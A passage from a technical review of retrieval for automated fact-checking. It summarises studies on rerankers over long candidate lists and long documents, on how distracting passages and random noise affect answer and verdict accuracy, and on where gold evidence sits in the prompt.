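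Adding the page title to each passage, which should restore lost context, worked well on Natural Questions, where Jina base's score rose from 0.68 to 0.78. On DRUID, most rerankers gained only 0.01 to 0.04, and GPT-4o mini did not improve. Hagström and colleagues attribute the small gains on DRUID to web page titles that were often missing or wrong.

### Longer lists of candidates

The rerankers in that test chose among a handful of passages, whereas Jacob and colleagues had rerankers score more than 5,000 documents per query. They used five academic datasets, including SciFact, and three company datasets covering financial filings, manufacturing manuals and software documentation. They limited each dataset to 10,000 irrelevant documents and cut every text to 512 tokens. Combining the datasets with three search methods and up to four rerankers gave 87 experiments, and in each they measured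 how recall in the top ten changed as the rerankers scored more documents.

In 75 of the 87 experiments, reranking beat the search alone for at least one list length, which is a generous test. In 44 experiments, reranking helped at some length but did worse than the search alone at the greatest length. The greatest length gave the best result in only 6 experiments. On SciFact, reranking helped in 10 of 12 experiments but ended up worse than the search alone in 5 of them.

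Jacob and colleagues looked at queries where recall had dropped between 100 and 5,000 candidates and found "phantom hits", documents that a reranker scored highly although they had no visible connection with the query. Some came from far down the candidate list, where documents ought to be easier to reject. For a SciFact claim about lactate levels in Gabonese children with a rare syndrome, dense search ranked the relevant study, on malaria in Gabonese children, sixth. Cohere's reranker moved that study down to 34th. It put in fourth place a document that describes a mouse model of bone-marrow cancer and then a sink with a built-in dishwasher, though dense search had ranked this document below 4,600th.

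Jacob and colleagues rejected missing labels as a cause of the decline after reading the rerankers' output. They found phantom hits, in which a reranker gives a high score to an irrelevant passage. Because they read only selected failures, their examples don't show how often this happens. They suggest that the training data is the cause. Researchers usually train a reranker on a few irrelevant passages per query, often ones picked by a search, so the training data seldom includes passages wholly unrelated to the query. The developers of one pair of models trained the embedding model with 16,384 random irrelevant passages and the reranker with four.

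Listwise reranking, in which a language model reads a batch of passages together and writes out their order, did not show the decline. GPT-4o mini, reading 20 documents at a time, kept improving as the list grew from 50 to 1,000, though Jacob and colleagues tested it with only one of their search methods. With 100 candidates, the model gave no usable order for about 5% of batches, nearly always because it found none of the documents relevant. In those cases the software kept the search's order. A batch with no relevant documents gives a fact-checker a reason to abstain, but software that always returns a ranking discards that information.

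Few fact-checking systems rerank thousands of documents, and over the range they do use, the length of the list seems to matter little. *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) reports tests with 20, 30, 50, 70 and 100 candidates for social media claims about science, in which 50 gave the best results on the development data by a small margin. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) reports that, for agents that search repeatedly, answer quality generally rose with the number of reranked documents, then levelled off or fell beyond 30 on one set of questions and 40 on another. The suggested cause is that the reranker reads all the documents in a single prompt, which gets too long, rather than phantom hits.

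### Rerankers that reason before they score

Reasoning before judging a passage might make rerankers less likely to favour passages that merely resemble the query. *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training two versions of the same reranker on the same 386,000 examples from a collection of web searches. One version answered "true" or "false" immediately, and the other, a reproduction of Rank1, wrote out its reasoning before it answered. Both reranked the top 100 passages retrieved by BM25.

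The version without reasoning scored higher on average at all three model sizes. With 7 billion parameters, its nDCG was 0.624 on web searches, compared with 0.574 for the reasoning version, and 0.310 compared with 0.278 on BRIGHT, a benchmark whose queries take reasoning to match with the right document. The researchers then replaced the reasoning version's thoughts with a single sentence saying that it had finished thinking. At the largest size, this raised its nDCG to 0.588 on web searches and 0.308 on BRIGHT.

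The difference comes from how the two versions score passages. On one set of web searches, the direct version gave 11.4% of passages a score between 0.1 and 0.9 and 19.7% a score above 0.9. The reasoning version gave almost no passages a score between 0.1 and 0.9 and put 29.0% above 0.9. Once it had concluded in its written reasoning that a passage was relevant, it gave a score close to 1, so partly relevant passages scored above 0.9 along with the best ones. Cai, Zhang and colleagues also report too little difference between scores in rerankers that judge one passage at a time, particularly those built on reasoning models.

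This affects filtering as well as order. With a cut-off of 0.5, 34% of the passages that the reasoning version accepted on that set were not highly relevant, against 29% for the direct version. Distractors tend to be partly relevant, so they are the kind of passage that moves into the top band. Meng and colleagues could move Rank1's cut-off with so little effect because its scores are close to 0 or 1. This makes the exact threshold less important, but it also means that an operator cannot exclude partly relevant passages by adjusting it.

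Jedidi and colleagues did not include claims in their tests, and their largest model was small by current standards. Reasoning did help on some subjects, including psychology, at the two smaller model sizes. To keep the comparison fair, they also trained without deliberately difficult irrelevant passages, which a commercial developer would normally include.

### The case for a strong reranker

*Beyond the Reranker* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) gives the best evidence that, despite these failures, a system would do worse without a reranker. Developers often add other techniques to improve a search, such as rewriting the query, summarising groups of documents, linking documents in a graph, sending each query to a suitable source or merging several ranked lists. The reported benefits of these techniques come almost entirely from tests on uniform collections, mainly Wikipedia. Singh and colleagues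 built HetDocQA, a benchmark that mixes code, tables, scientific papers, formatted notes and ordinary prose, and compared eight methods on it in one shared pipeline, with two uniform collections as controls.

A strong cross-encoder, the usual kind of reranker, accounted for most of the pipeline's quality. Once it was in place, only query expansion and a method the researchers designed gave further reliable gains. Their method sets a separate threshold for accepting passages from each source of scores. It helped only on the mixed collection, which fits the earlier point that scores from different sources are not comparable. Summaries, graphs, routing and merging ranked lists gave no reliable gains.

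The design deserves some trust because Singh and colleagues marked the relevant stretch of text instead of whole chunks, so the labels do not depend on how a pipeline cuts its documents. They also kept the test collections separate from the rest and corrected for the number of comparisons. A fact-checker that searches news, tables and papers together faces a similar mixture, although HetDocQA contains questions and its results do not cover verdicts. The finding is also relative, since a reranker can contribute more than every other component and still leave distractors among the top passages.

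*Rerank Before You Reason*, by Sharifymoghaddam and Lin, measures how reranking affects the accuracy of final answers, which is closer to the accuracy of a fact-checking verdict than a ranking score is. It tests agents that answer hard questions through many rounds of search on the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark. Reranking consistently improved both the search results and the final answers, and a moderate amount often helped more than letting the agent reason for longer during its search.

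How much a reranker improves results depends on the ranking method it replaces. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) compares rerankers with the best dense model, scoring the same candidates. Across all 551 tasks, only one reranker beat the dense model. An English-only cross-encoder also beat it on short English queries with short documents, while the performance of multilingual cross-encoders fell sharply on long queries. The Eiffel Tower claim has 68 characters, just within the benchmark's 70-character limit for short queries, but a claim that includes its full context, as decontextualised claims often do, would exceed that limit.

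A reranker's results also depend on the candidates it receives. *When Rerankers Work Together* (2026) tests using a fast model to narrow down the candidates before a slower, more precise reranker chooses among them. Adding a simple fast model in front of one cross-encoder raised the share of evidence retained by 21.8 points and question-answering scores by 7.0, and the system ran 1.58 times as fast. Using BM25 for this step lowered the final quality. However, each of the precise rerankers discarded evidence that the fast model alone would have kept when allowed the same amount of text.

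### Commercial rerankers in November 2026

The rerankers in the DRUID and long-list tests date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are better. Gruber compared nine dedicated rerankers with 19 of the newer models that return a probability instead of text, such as Jev. Some of these ran in two ways, making 31 systems in all. They reranked the same candidates on 35 test sets with 3,315 different queries. Averaged over six groups of test sets, the searches scored an nDCG of 0.426 without reranking, while Voyage Rerank 3, Cohere Rerank 4 Pro and Perplexity Decider v1.2 all reached 0.540.

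Results varied widely across systems and test sets. On short web passages found by BM25, the best system raised nDCG from 0.493 to 0.766. On chunks that a good embedding model had already ranked, the largest gain was from 0.579 to 0.629, and an older open reranker, bge-reranker-v2-m3, made the order significantly worse. The weakest system overall, a small model from the MiniLM family, averaged 0.422, just below the average without reranking. On Touché-2020, a set of arguments about controversial questions, no system reached BM25's score of 0.442.

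Rerankers failed most clearly on long documents. Gruber used 10,000 German documents, half of them longer than about 8,400 tokens, and gave the rerankers only the first 1,024 or 8,192 tokens of each candidate. The table shows the nDCG for some of the systems after a good dense search and after a weak one.

| System | Good search, 1,024 tokens | Good search, 8,192 tokens | Weak search, 1,024 tokens | Weak search, 8,192 tokens |
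|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.257 | 0.257 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 (multiple choice) | 0.524 | 0.653 | 0.328 | 0.357 |
| Cohere Rerank 4 Pro | 0.479 | 0.639 | 0.316 | 0.354 |
| Voyage Rerank 2.5 | 0.454 | 0.664 | 0.307 | 0.364 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 0.447 | 0.592 | 0.311 | 0.342 |

When documents were cut to the shorter length, all 31 rerankers did worse than the stronger search on its own. That search had processed up to 30,000 tokens of each document, while the rerankers reordered its results using only the introduction. At the longer length, 23 of the 31 did significantly better than the search alone. After the weaker search, almost every reranker improved the results even at the shorter length.

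Some rerankers truncate long documents without the user noticing. Gruber placed a sentence that answered the query at different points in a document of about 7,000 tokens. Cohere Rerank 3.5 gave the document a score of 0.85 when the sentence was near the start. When the sentence came after the first 5,000 tokens, the score was 0.02, the same as for a copy without the sentence. Cohere's newer models passed the test.

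The loss from truncation is probably smaller for news. The German queries were based on paragraphs anywhere in a document, whereas news reports usually put the main facts first. On one set of news articles, reading the whole text instead of the first 512 tokens raised Perplexity Decider v1.2's score only from 0.654 to 0.676. But a claim often depends on a detail further down, such as a date or a qualification. Cutting pages into passages before reranking avoids the problem but separates each passage from its context.

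SciFact is the only dataset of claims in Gruber's comparison. When asked about one abstract at a time, Perplexity Decider v1.2 scored 0.800, against 0.679 for BM25. The question defined a relevant passage as one that "answers, supports or contradicts" the query, which suits a claim better than plain relevance does. Five alternative wordings of the multiple-choice version changed the results of two Perplexity models by about 0.01 or less. GPT-4o improved far more on DRUID, where the test started from a bare claim with no hint of its purpose and so left more room for improvement.

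In the multiple-choice version, the model sees all the candidates together and picks the most relevant one. This costs less, but some models rely on the order in which the candidates arrive. When Gruber shuffled the SciFact candidates, Perplexity Decider v1.2's score fell from 0.787 to 0.657, below BM25's. Its successor's score fell from 0.802 to 0.753, and GPT-6 Luna's did not fall. In most pipelines the candidates arrive in a sensible order, so this reliance does no harm. A fact-checker that combines results from several sources without merging their ranks has no such order, and for this case Gruber recommends asking about each passage separately.

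Sending all the candidates in one request also means that a single irrelevant passage can keep the model from ranking the good evidence beside it, by triggering a content filter. Google's filter blocked 6.8% of all queries to Gemini Decision 1 because of words in the candidate passages, although the benchmarks are public and harmless. Gruber scored these queries as zero. A fact-checking system could fall back on the search's order, but it would then lose the reranker's help on subjects that trigger the filter.

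## Controlled experiments on passages that mislead question answering

Controlled experiments can measure how a useless passage affects a model's answer, which ranking benchmarks cannot. The researcher takes a question and a gold passage that answers it, adds one passage of a known kind, and measures how much less often the model answers correctly. If nothing else changes, the added passage caused the difference.

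Nearly all of these experiments use short factual questions, because software can grade the answers. A response usually counts as correct if it contains the reference answer word for word, so "George Washington" passes where the reference is "Washington". The added passage must not contain a paraphrase of the answer or make a different answer correct. Amiraz and colleagues used a second model to check their candidate passages and dropped any that implied the reference answer. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which tests reasoning models, a language model is instructed to write distractors that leave the correct answer unchanged.

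### The distracting effect

Amiraz and colleagues gave a model a question q and a single irrelevant passage p. The prompt told the model to answer from the passage, to ignore its own knowledge, and to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain an answer. The right reply is therefore always to abstain. The distracting effect of the passage is the probability that the model does not:

$$DE_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

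A score of 0 means the model is certain to abstain, and a score of 1 means it is certain to answer. The researchers read the probability from the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", so scoring requires no text generation and little compute. They call a distractor hard if it scores above 0.8 and weak if it scores below 0.2.

The score's main weakness is that a model may ignore the instruction to abstain and answer from parametric knowledge, which raises the score of every passage for that question. Falcon-3-3B, one of the smallest models tested, often ignored the instruction, so almost every passage received a high score. Amiraz and colleagues argue that this error cancels out because they use the score to compare passages for the same question. This argument does not apply to the cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.2, which are absolute.

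They collected distractors by searching and by writing. A dense search of Wikipedia supplied the highest-ranked irrelevant passage for each question, with and without a reranker that reordered the top 20. A variant of the search subtracted the answer's vector from the question's:

$$E(q,a)=E_Q(q)-\lambda\,E_D(a)$$

For a question about the height of the Eiffel Tower, this should favour pages that discuss the tower but omit the figure 330. With λ = 1, it found distractors that the ordinary search missed. With λ = 2, the results drifted off topic, and their average distracting effect was only 0.08. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote passages of the four forms described earlier (topic only, hypothetical, denial and hedge).

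With Llama-3.1-8B as the reader, the reranked search supplied the most distracting passage, alone or tied, for 52% of questions. Written denials alone were the most distracting for 9% of questions, compared with 8% for the reranked search alone. Passages that only shared the topic came last. This supports the earlier guess that the Tokyo Tower passage, which contains a number of the right kind, is more misleading than the one about iron expanding in the heat.

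A passage that mentions a wrong answer can mislead a model even when the passage says the answer is wrong. One question asked which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the gold passage gave the correct answer, *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor passage stated that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Given both passages, Falcon-3-3B answered "Smokey and the Bandit II".

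### What reranking does to the passages that remain

Amiraz and colleagues found that the average distracting effect of irrelevant passages fell steadily from the first rank to the twentieth. Reranking raised it throughout the top five, since irrelevant passages that get past a stricter filter tend to be more convincing. The reranker only reorders the same 20 passages, but it moves the most distracting ones into the positions that the system passes on.

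That finding concerns the average irrelevant passage, but whether a system ends up worse off also depends on how much evidence the reranker brings up. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, where RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) means giving a model retrieved passages to answer from. They searched 27 million Wikipedia passages for questions from three datasets, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge which results were relevant, and scored the rest by their distracting effect.

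| Search | Questions with a hard distractor in the top 5 | Questions with a hard distractor in the top 10 | Accuracy with the top 5 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 37% | 51% | 51.2% |
| BM25 and reranker | 49% | 60% | 59.3% |
| Dense | 50% | 63% | 68.0% |
| Dense and reranker | 53% | 66% | 68.5% |

The accuracy figures are for Qwen 2.5 7B, reading the passages in ranked order. Each improvement to the search gave the model hard distractors on more questions, yet accuracy still rose. With BM25, reranking put a hard distractor in the top five for a further 12% of questions but raised accuracy by 8 points. The reranker still helps, but the irrelevant passages it leaves in the results are not typical of irrelevant passages in the collection.

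In more than 60% of the paper's test questions, the top ten retrieved passages included a hard distractor. The paper overstates this result when it concludes that retrievers return passages which "degrade answer accuracy in more than 60% of our test questions", because it counted questions whether or not the final answer changed.

The model's knowledge from training probably did not inflate these shares much. Without any passage, Qwen 2.5 7B could answer 69% of the quiz questions in TriviaQA but only 20% of the questions in PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. If the scores mainly reflected memory, TriviaQA should have had the most hard distractors. After dense search and reranking it had the fewest, with hard distractors in 45% of its top-ten results, compared with 76% for PopQA. TriviaQA's answers may also appear in more passages, which would leave fewer irrelevant ones to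 count.

### The cost of one distractor

Amiraz and colleagues then returned the gold passage to the prompt and added either a weak or a hard distractor. They tested both orders of the two passages and averaged the results. The questions came from the Natural Questions dataset.

| Model | Gold passage only | With a weak distractor | With a hard distractor | Loss from the hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
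| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 |

A hard distractor lowered every model's score by about 6 to 11 points. In the Llama family, the drop nearly halved from 3 to 8 billion parameters but shrank by less than one more point from 8 to 70 billion. The prompt always contained the answer, so missing evidence did not cause the drop.

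The models largely agreed on which passages were distracting. The Spearman correlation between two models' scores, which is 1 if they rank the passages identically and 0 if their rankings are unrelated, ranged from 0.47 to 0.76. Amiraz and colleagues conclude that the distracting effect is a property of the passage and depends little on the model. A correlation of 0.47 is weak support for that, and their examples are mixed. The passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* scored 0.97 with Llama-3.2-3B and 0.04 with Llama-3.3-70B, while all seven models gave a score of 1.0 to a passage about the Japanese cartoon *One Piece*. The question asked when the series first aired on Cartoon Network (April 2005), and the passage gave the date when the channel began showing a later English version (September 2007).

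Larger models seem to have learnt to discount an answer that the passage denies. A true statement about a slightly different event is harder to discount, because nothing in the passage shows that the event is the wrong one. The outdated Eiffel Tower page is similar to the cartoon example, since it describes a real antenna and a height that was once correct.

### Position and order

A model's accuracy also depends on where the evidence is in the prompt. Cuconasu and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B prompts with one gold passage and four weak distractors. The model was right 82.7% of the time when the gold passage came last, next to the question, and 79.0% when it came second. Position also matters for distractors. A hard distractor lowered accuracy by about 6 points in the middle of the prompt and about 7 at the end.

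This suggests putting the best passages in the favoured positions. The researchers compared five orders on real search results: the ranked order, its reverse, a random shuffle, one with the top-ranked passages where gold passages had worked best, and one with them where distractors had done least harm. With five passages, no order differed significantly from the shuffle, and the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B stayed between 74.3% and 75.5%. With ten passages, only one combination of search and order did better than shuffling.

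This happens because lower-ranked passages are less distracting. Relevant passages and hard distractors both rank near the top of the list, so an order that favours relevant passages also favours distractors. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) likewise reports that moving relevant passages to the front still fails when distracting passages stay in the prompt.

### The dispute over random passages

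*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) reported a surprising result that appeared to show that some noise helps a model. It compared distractors from a dense search with passages drawn at random from 21 million Wikipedia passages, using 10,000 questions and four open models with at most 7 billion parameters.

As expected, retrieved distractors reduced accuracy. With the gold passage next to the question, Llama 2 answered 56.4% of questions correctly. Adding one distractor reduced this to 42.8%, and adding eighteen reduced it to 37.8%. One random passage also reduced accuracy, to 48.6%, but fourteen raised it to 58.6%, above the score with the gold passage alone. The accuracy of MPT, another of the models, rose from 21.5% to 29.1% with eight random passages.

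Random passages did not always help. Adding eight of them lowered Falcon's accuracy from 43.3% to 37.0%. When the gold passage was farthest from the question in the prompt, eighteen random passages cut Llama 2's accuracy to 34.7%. The paper's well-known improvement of "up to 35%" is a relative gain from a different test, in which the prompt was not guaranteed to include the gold passage. There, adding fifteen random passages to four retrieved ones raised Llama 2's accuracy from 18.7% to 25.3%. Reddit posts and strings of random words also helped, so the content of the added text could not explain the gain. The paper's tentative explanation is that models sometimes concentrate their attention on too few tokens, and that extra text spreads it out.

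Leto, Bhati and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG*, could not reproduce the gain. They gave two 7-billion-parameter models five gold passages for each question and added five others. None of the added passages, from the most similar to the least, raised accuracy above the level with gold passages alone. The more similar passages also did no more harm than the less similar ones, which counts against the idea that similar passages are more distracting. Mistral's score fell from 50.7 to 49.9 with passages ranked just below the top and to 49.2 with passages ranked near a hundredth, both within the margin of error.

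Several features of that test make distraction hard to detect. Five gold passages outweigh a distractor better than one does. The prompt warned the model that some results might be irrelevant. Leto and colleagues chose noise by similarity alone, so some of it may have contained the answer. The score also rewards a long answer for including the right names and dates, even if it includes wrong ones too. But when Mistral was asked to cite its sources, the distractors led it to give more citations that its statements did not need, and citation precision fell from 62.3 to 55.4. That loss would matter in a fact-checking system that shows users its evidence.

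*More Documents, Same Length* (2025) partially supports the 2024 finding. When random Wikipedia paragraphs replaced the retrieved distractors, large models improved as the number of documents grew. But the same models did significantly better with only the supporting documents than in the main tests with extra text.

*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough check. It reproduced the original results and then changed the set-up one element at a time. The original set-up asked for at most five tokens, told the model to write "NO-RES" if no document held the answer, and cut every response off after 15 tokens. It also gave chat models plain text without their chat template, the markers that separate instructions from replies. The revised version used the template, allowed 100 tokens and dropped the "NO-RES" instruction. The table gives accuracy in per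 cent, with the gold passage next to the question.

| Model | Original prompt, gold only | Original prompt, 14 random passages | Revised prompt, gold only | Revised prompt, 14 random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon 3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

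Under the revised prompt, adding fourteen random passages lowered every model's accuracy, by between about a quarter of a point and two and a half points. The gain in the original study came from an artificially weak baseline. Llama 3 was the most extreme case. When given only the gold passage, it mostly responded with blanks to fill in, followed by a note such as "(extract max 5 tokens)". Random passages made this failure rarer, so accuracy rose sharply without the model reading the evidence any better. Compressing the models to 4 bits, as the original study did, was not the main cause of the gain.

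Random passages do little harm, and they don't help when the prompt is sensible. Passages that resemble an answer are clearly harmful, though perhaps less than the 2024 figures suggest. Llama 2 lost nearly 14 points from one retrieved distractor, but part of that loss may be due to the faults of the original prompt, since Mazuryk and colleagues reran only the tests with random passages under the better one. Amiraz and colleagues also found smaller losses, of 6 to 11 points, in newer models given distractors chosen for being hard.

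With the template and the longer limit but the "NO-RES" instruction kept, adding random text still raised Llama 2's accuracy, from 54.7% to 68.9%. Half of its wrong responses with the gold passage alone contained "NO-RES". The random text had changed how readily the model abstained. A fact-checker cannot solve this by removing the option to abstain, since "not enough information" is one of its verdicts. A milder wording, which let models reply that they were unsure, mostly removed the gain from random text, but it lowered accuracy with the gold passage alone by 3 to 11 points compared with the revised prompt. That wording also asked for short answers, so abstention may not explain the whole difference.

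### How many distractors it takes

A verifier usually reads several passages, and each added distractor may do less harm than the one before. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) filled prompts of 128,000 tokens with one gold passage and roughly a thousand others, and varied the share that were on topic. The on-topic passages came from a BM25 search, and GPT-4o mini removed any that contained the answer. The remaining text was either random Wikipedia passages or a repeated filler sentence.

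For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions with filler, the first tenth of the on-topic distractors caused 58% of the loss in accuracy, compared with the 10% expected if every distractor did equal harm. The same early drop appeared in most of the models and datasets tested.

They explain this by the gaps between attention scores discussed earlier. In the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that locate relevant text, gold tokens scored 7 to 10 above filler tokens but only 2 to 3 above tokens from on-topic distractors. An on-topic token therefore got between a seventh and a twentieth of a gold token's attention weight, while a filler token got a thousandth or less.

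This example has one gold passage and 100 distractors of the same length, with gaps of 2.5 for on-topic passages and 8 for filler, and leaves out the rest of the prompt. The gold passage gets 97% of the attention if all 100 distractors are filler, 54% if 10 are on topic, and 11% if all 100 are. The first ten on-topic passages cause half of the total drop.

Gao and colleagues tried to sharpen the model's attention by changing the softmax function after training. This should have favoured the gold passage, but accuracy fell. They suggest that the model had adapted to the original function during training.

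They also separated the effect of distractors from the effect of prompt length. Shortening the prompt from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens helped equally whether they deleted on-topic passages or random ones. Deleting on-topic passages helped more only when almost none were left. Fact-checking prompts are far shorter, so these figures may not apply to them, but the 2024 results show a similar pattern, with Llama 2's accuracy falling nearly three quarters as much with one distractor as with eighteen. When a verifier reads ten retrieved passages, a single distractor makes up a tenth of the evidence.

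### Training on hard distractors

Amiraz and colleagues used their collection to fine-tune two Llama models on 800 questions, each with five passages. One version of the training set used the top five search results, another used the top five after reranking, and a third used hard distractors. In the third version, half of the questions came with one relevant passage and four highly distracting ones, and the other half came with five distractors.

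Training on hard distractors raised the 3-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, to 74.5%, compared with 67.8% for the best alternative. The 8-billion-parameter model gained less, and on PopQA it did no better than after training on reranked results.

Most of the gain came from questions for which no passage contained the answer. On Natural Questions, the larger model answered 12.8% of these correctly before training, 19.9% after training on reranked results and 32.0% after training on hard distractors. When a passage did contain the answer, the model trained on hard distractors did slightly worse than the one trained on reranked results (59.8% against 63.2%), but still better than the untrained model.

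These gains are less useful for fact-checking than they look. The model was trained to give the correct answer even when none of the five passages contained it, so it learnt to ignore the passages in those cases and answer from parametric knowledge. A fact-checker without evidence should abstain. Adapting the method to fact-checking would require making "not enough information" the target for the half of the examples without evidence. The study did not test that version, which might make the model more cautious rather than more accurate.

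### From questions to claims

The distracting effect is easy to adapt to fact-checking. With a claim in place of the question and "not enough information" in place of "NO-RESPONSE", it measures how often one useless passage makes a verifier commit to a verdict. Amiraz and colleagues argue that the score suits any task in which a model must separate relevant from distracting text. For claims that nobody has written about, it is a closer guide than the accuracy lost when a distracting passage is added beside a gold passage, because these claims have no gold passage. It also fits the result of Pavlíček and colleagues, whose verifier stopped abstaining when they widened their search to all of Wikipedia.

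Accuracy transfers less well from question answering to fact-checking, because a model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. If a model asked for the Eiffel Tower's height copies an outdated page, its answer will be marked wrong. But if it relies on the outdated figure of 324 metres to check the false claim that the antenna raised the tower to 335 metres, it will call the claim refuted and be marked right. The same mistake on the true claim counts as an error. A test on verdicts therefore needs true and false versions of each claim, or the score will partly hide distraction towards "refuted".

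Distractors are also harder to choose for claims than for questions. For a question, software can discard any passage that contains the answer. A claim has no answer string, so someone must judge whether each passage bears on the claim's truth. Verifiers fail at this same judgement when the passage is an outdated page or a report of a similar event. Generated distractors may help, since the experimenter decides what they assert. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that models could easily set aside passages borrowed from other questions, but had more trouble with generated passages that asserted a plausible wrong answer.

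These experiments differ most from real fact-checking in how often the model already knows the answer. Without any passage, Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered 75% of the Natural Questions sample and 92% of the TriviaQA sample used by Cuconasu and colleagues, so it could often reject a distractor because it already knew the answer. On PopQA it scored 50%, and the smaller models scored 20% to 31%. The position of the gold passage also affected those smaller models more on PopQA than on the other datasets. A claim about last week's news is more like a PopQA question, so a distractor may well reduce accuracy by more than the 6 points that Llama-3.3-70B lost on Natural Questions.

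## Controlled experiments on verdicts from prepared evidence

Researchers can test verdicts in the same controlled way by removing the search step. They prepare a packet of evidence for each claim, give every verifier the same packet, and vary only the passages around the gold evidence or whether the packet contains gold evidence at all.

### Three ways a verdict goes wrong

A single accuracy figure can hide three different failures:

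- **Wrong decision.** The packet settles the claim, but the verifier gives the wrong verdict. For example, it refutes the true claim about the Eiffel Tower's antenna because of the older page, although the 2022 news report is in the same packet.
- **Needless abstention.** The packet settles the claim, but the verifier answers "not enough information", perhaps because the news report says "Tuesday" and not "March 2022".
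- **Decision without support.** The packet does not settle the claim, but the verifier supports or refutes it anyway.

A model can make a correct decision without supporting evidence by remembering the answer or guessing, and accuracy counts this as a success. In practice, a needless abstention leaves a claim for a person to check, while a wrong decision results in a published error with sources attached.

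### Gold evidence buried in unrelated text

The simplest kind of noise is text unrelated to the claim. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, tested five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 4,000 claims each from HOVER and FEVEROUS, which draw their evidence from Wikipedia, and 907 climate claims from ClimateFEVER. The models had to answer "supports" or "refutes" for each claim.

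Each model first judged the claims without evidence, then with the gold evidence. The researchers then surrounded the evidence with filler from Wikipedia's article on the llama (the animal). They placed the evidence at eleven positions, from start to end, in prompts of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the lowest and highest accuracy across the four lengths when the evidence is placed 80% of the way through the prompt.

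| Dataset | Model | Claim alone | Gold evidence alone | Gold evidence buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 55 | 61 | 52–56 |
| HOVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 53 | 63 | 52–56 |
| HOVER | Qwen3-8B | 61 | 63 | 52–58 |
| HOVER | Qwen3-32B | 64 | 65 | 54–57 |
| HOVER | Llama-3.1-70B | 58 | 63 | 59–61 |
| FEVEROUS | Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | 76 | 47–59 |
| FEVEROUS | Qwen2.5-7B | 62 | 82 | 53–63 |
| FEVEROUS | Qwen3-8B | 61 | 81 | 53–66 |
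| FEVEROUS | Qwen3-32B | 64 | 82 | 73–82 |
| FEVEROUS | Llama-3.1-70B | 62 | 82 | 70–83 |
| ClimateFEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 72 | 80 | 42–67 |
| ClimateFEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | 79 | 33–44 |
| ClimateFEVER | Qwen3-8B | 79 | 83 | 33–47 |
| ClimateFEVER | Qwen3-32B | 82 | 85 | 70–77 |
| ClimateFEVER | Llama-3.1-70B | 83 | 84 | 44–65 |

In 12 of the 15 rows, the model was less accurate with buried evidence than with the claim alone for at least one prompt length. In 8 rows, this was true at all four lengths.

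The losses were largest on ClimateFEVER, where the models already knew most of the answers. The published accuracy and recall figures imply that about seven in ten of these claims have the same verdict. An accuracy of 33% with filler therefore means that the model mostly gave the rarer verdict instead of guessing at random. The models could not abstain, so every failure appears as a wrong decision, but some of them might have answered "not enough information" if they had been given that option.

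Bernardelle and colleagues identify Qwen3-32B as the most robust model, and on FEVEROUS it was nearly unaffected. At its best prompt length, it scored 81% to 84% wherever the evidence was placed, compared with 82% when given the evidence alone. Even at its worst length, it stayed above the 64% it scored when given only the claim.

They also write that this model's average stayed above its claim-only level at every position and length, but their detailed figures do not quite match this. When the evidence was 80% of the way through a 4,000-token prompt, the model's average over the three datasets was at most 68%, against 70% from the claims alone. The losses were on HOVER and ClimateFEVER. Size alone does not explain why this model did relatively well, since Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters and lost far more on ClimateFEVER.

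Position mattered most for the smaller models. On FEVEROUS, Llama-3.1-8B scored 56% to 70% with the evidence at the start of the prompt, 46% to 53% with it halfway through and 55% to 67% with it at the end. The effect of position helps reconcile these results with the finding that random passages do little harm in question answering, where the gold passage stood next to the question. Prompt length had a less regular effect. Accuracy generally fell as prompts grew, but both Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000.

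A verifier that reads five to eight short passages gets a prompt about as long as the shortest of these, or shorter, so the results for 16,000 tokens apply better to systems that read whole web pages. The filler is also easier to dismiss than what a search would return for, for example, a claim about sea levels.

### Evidence mixed with look-alike passages

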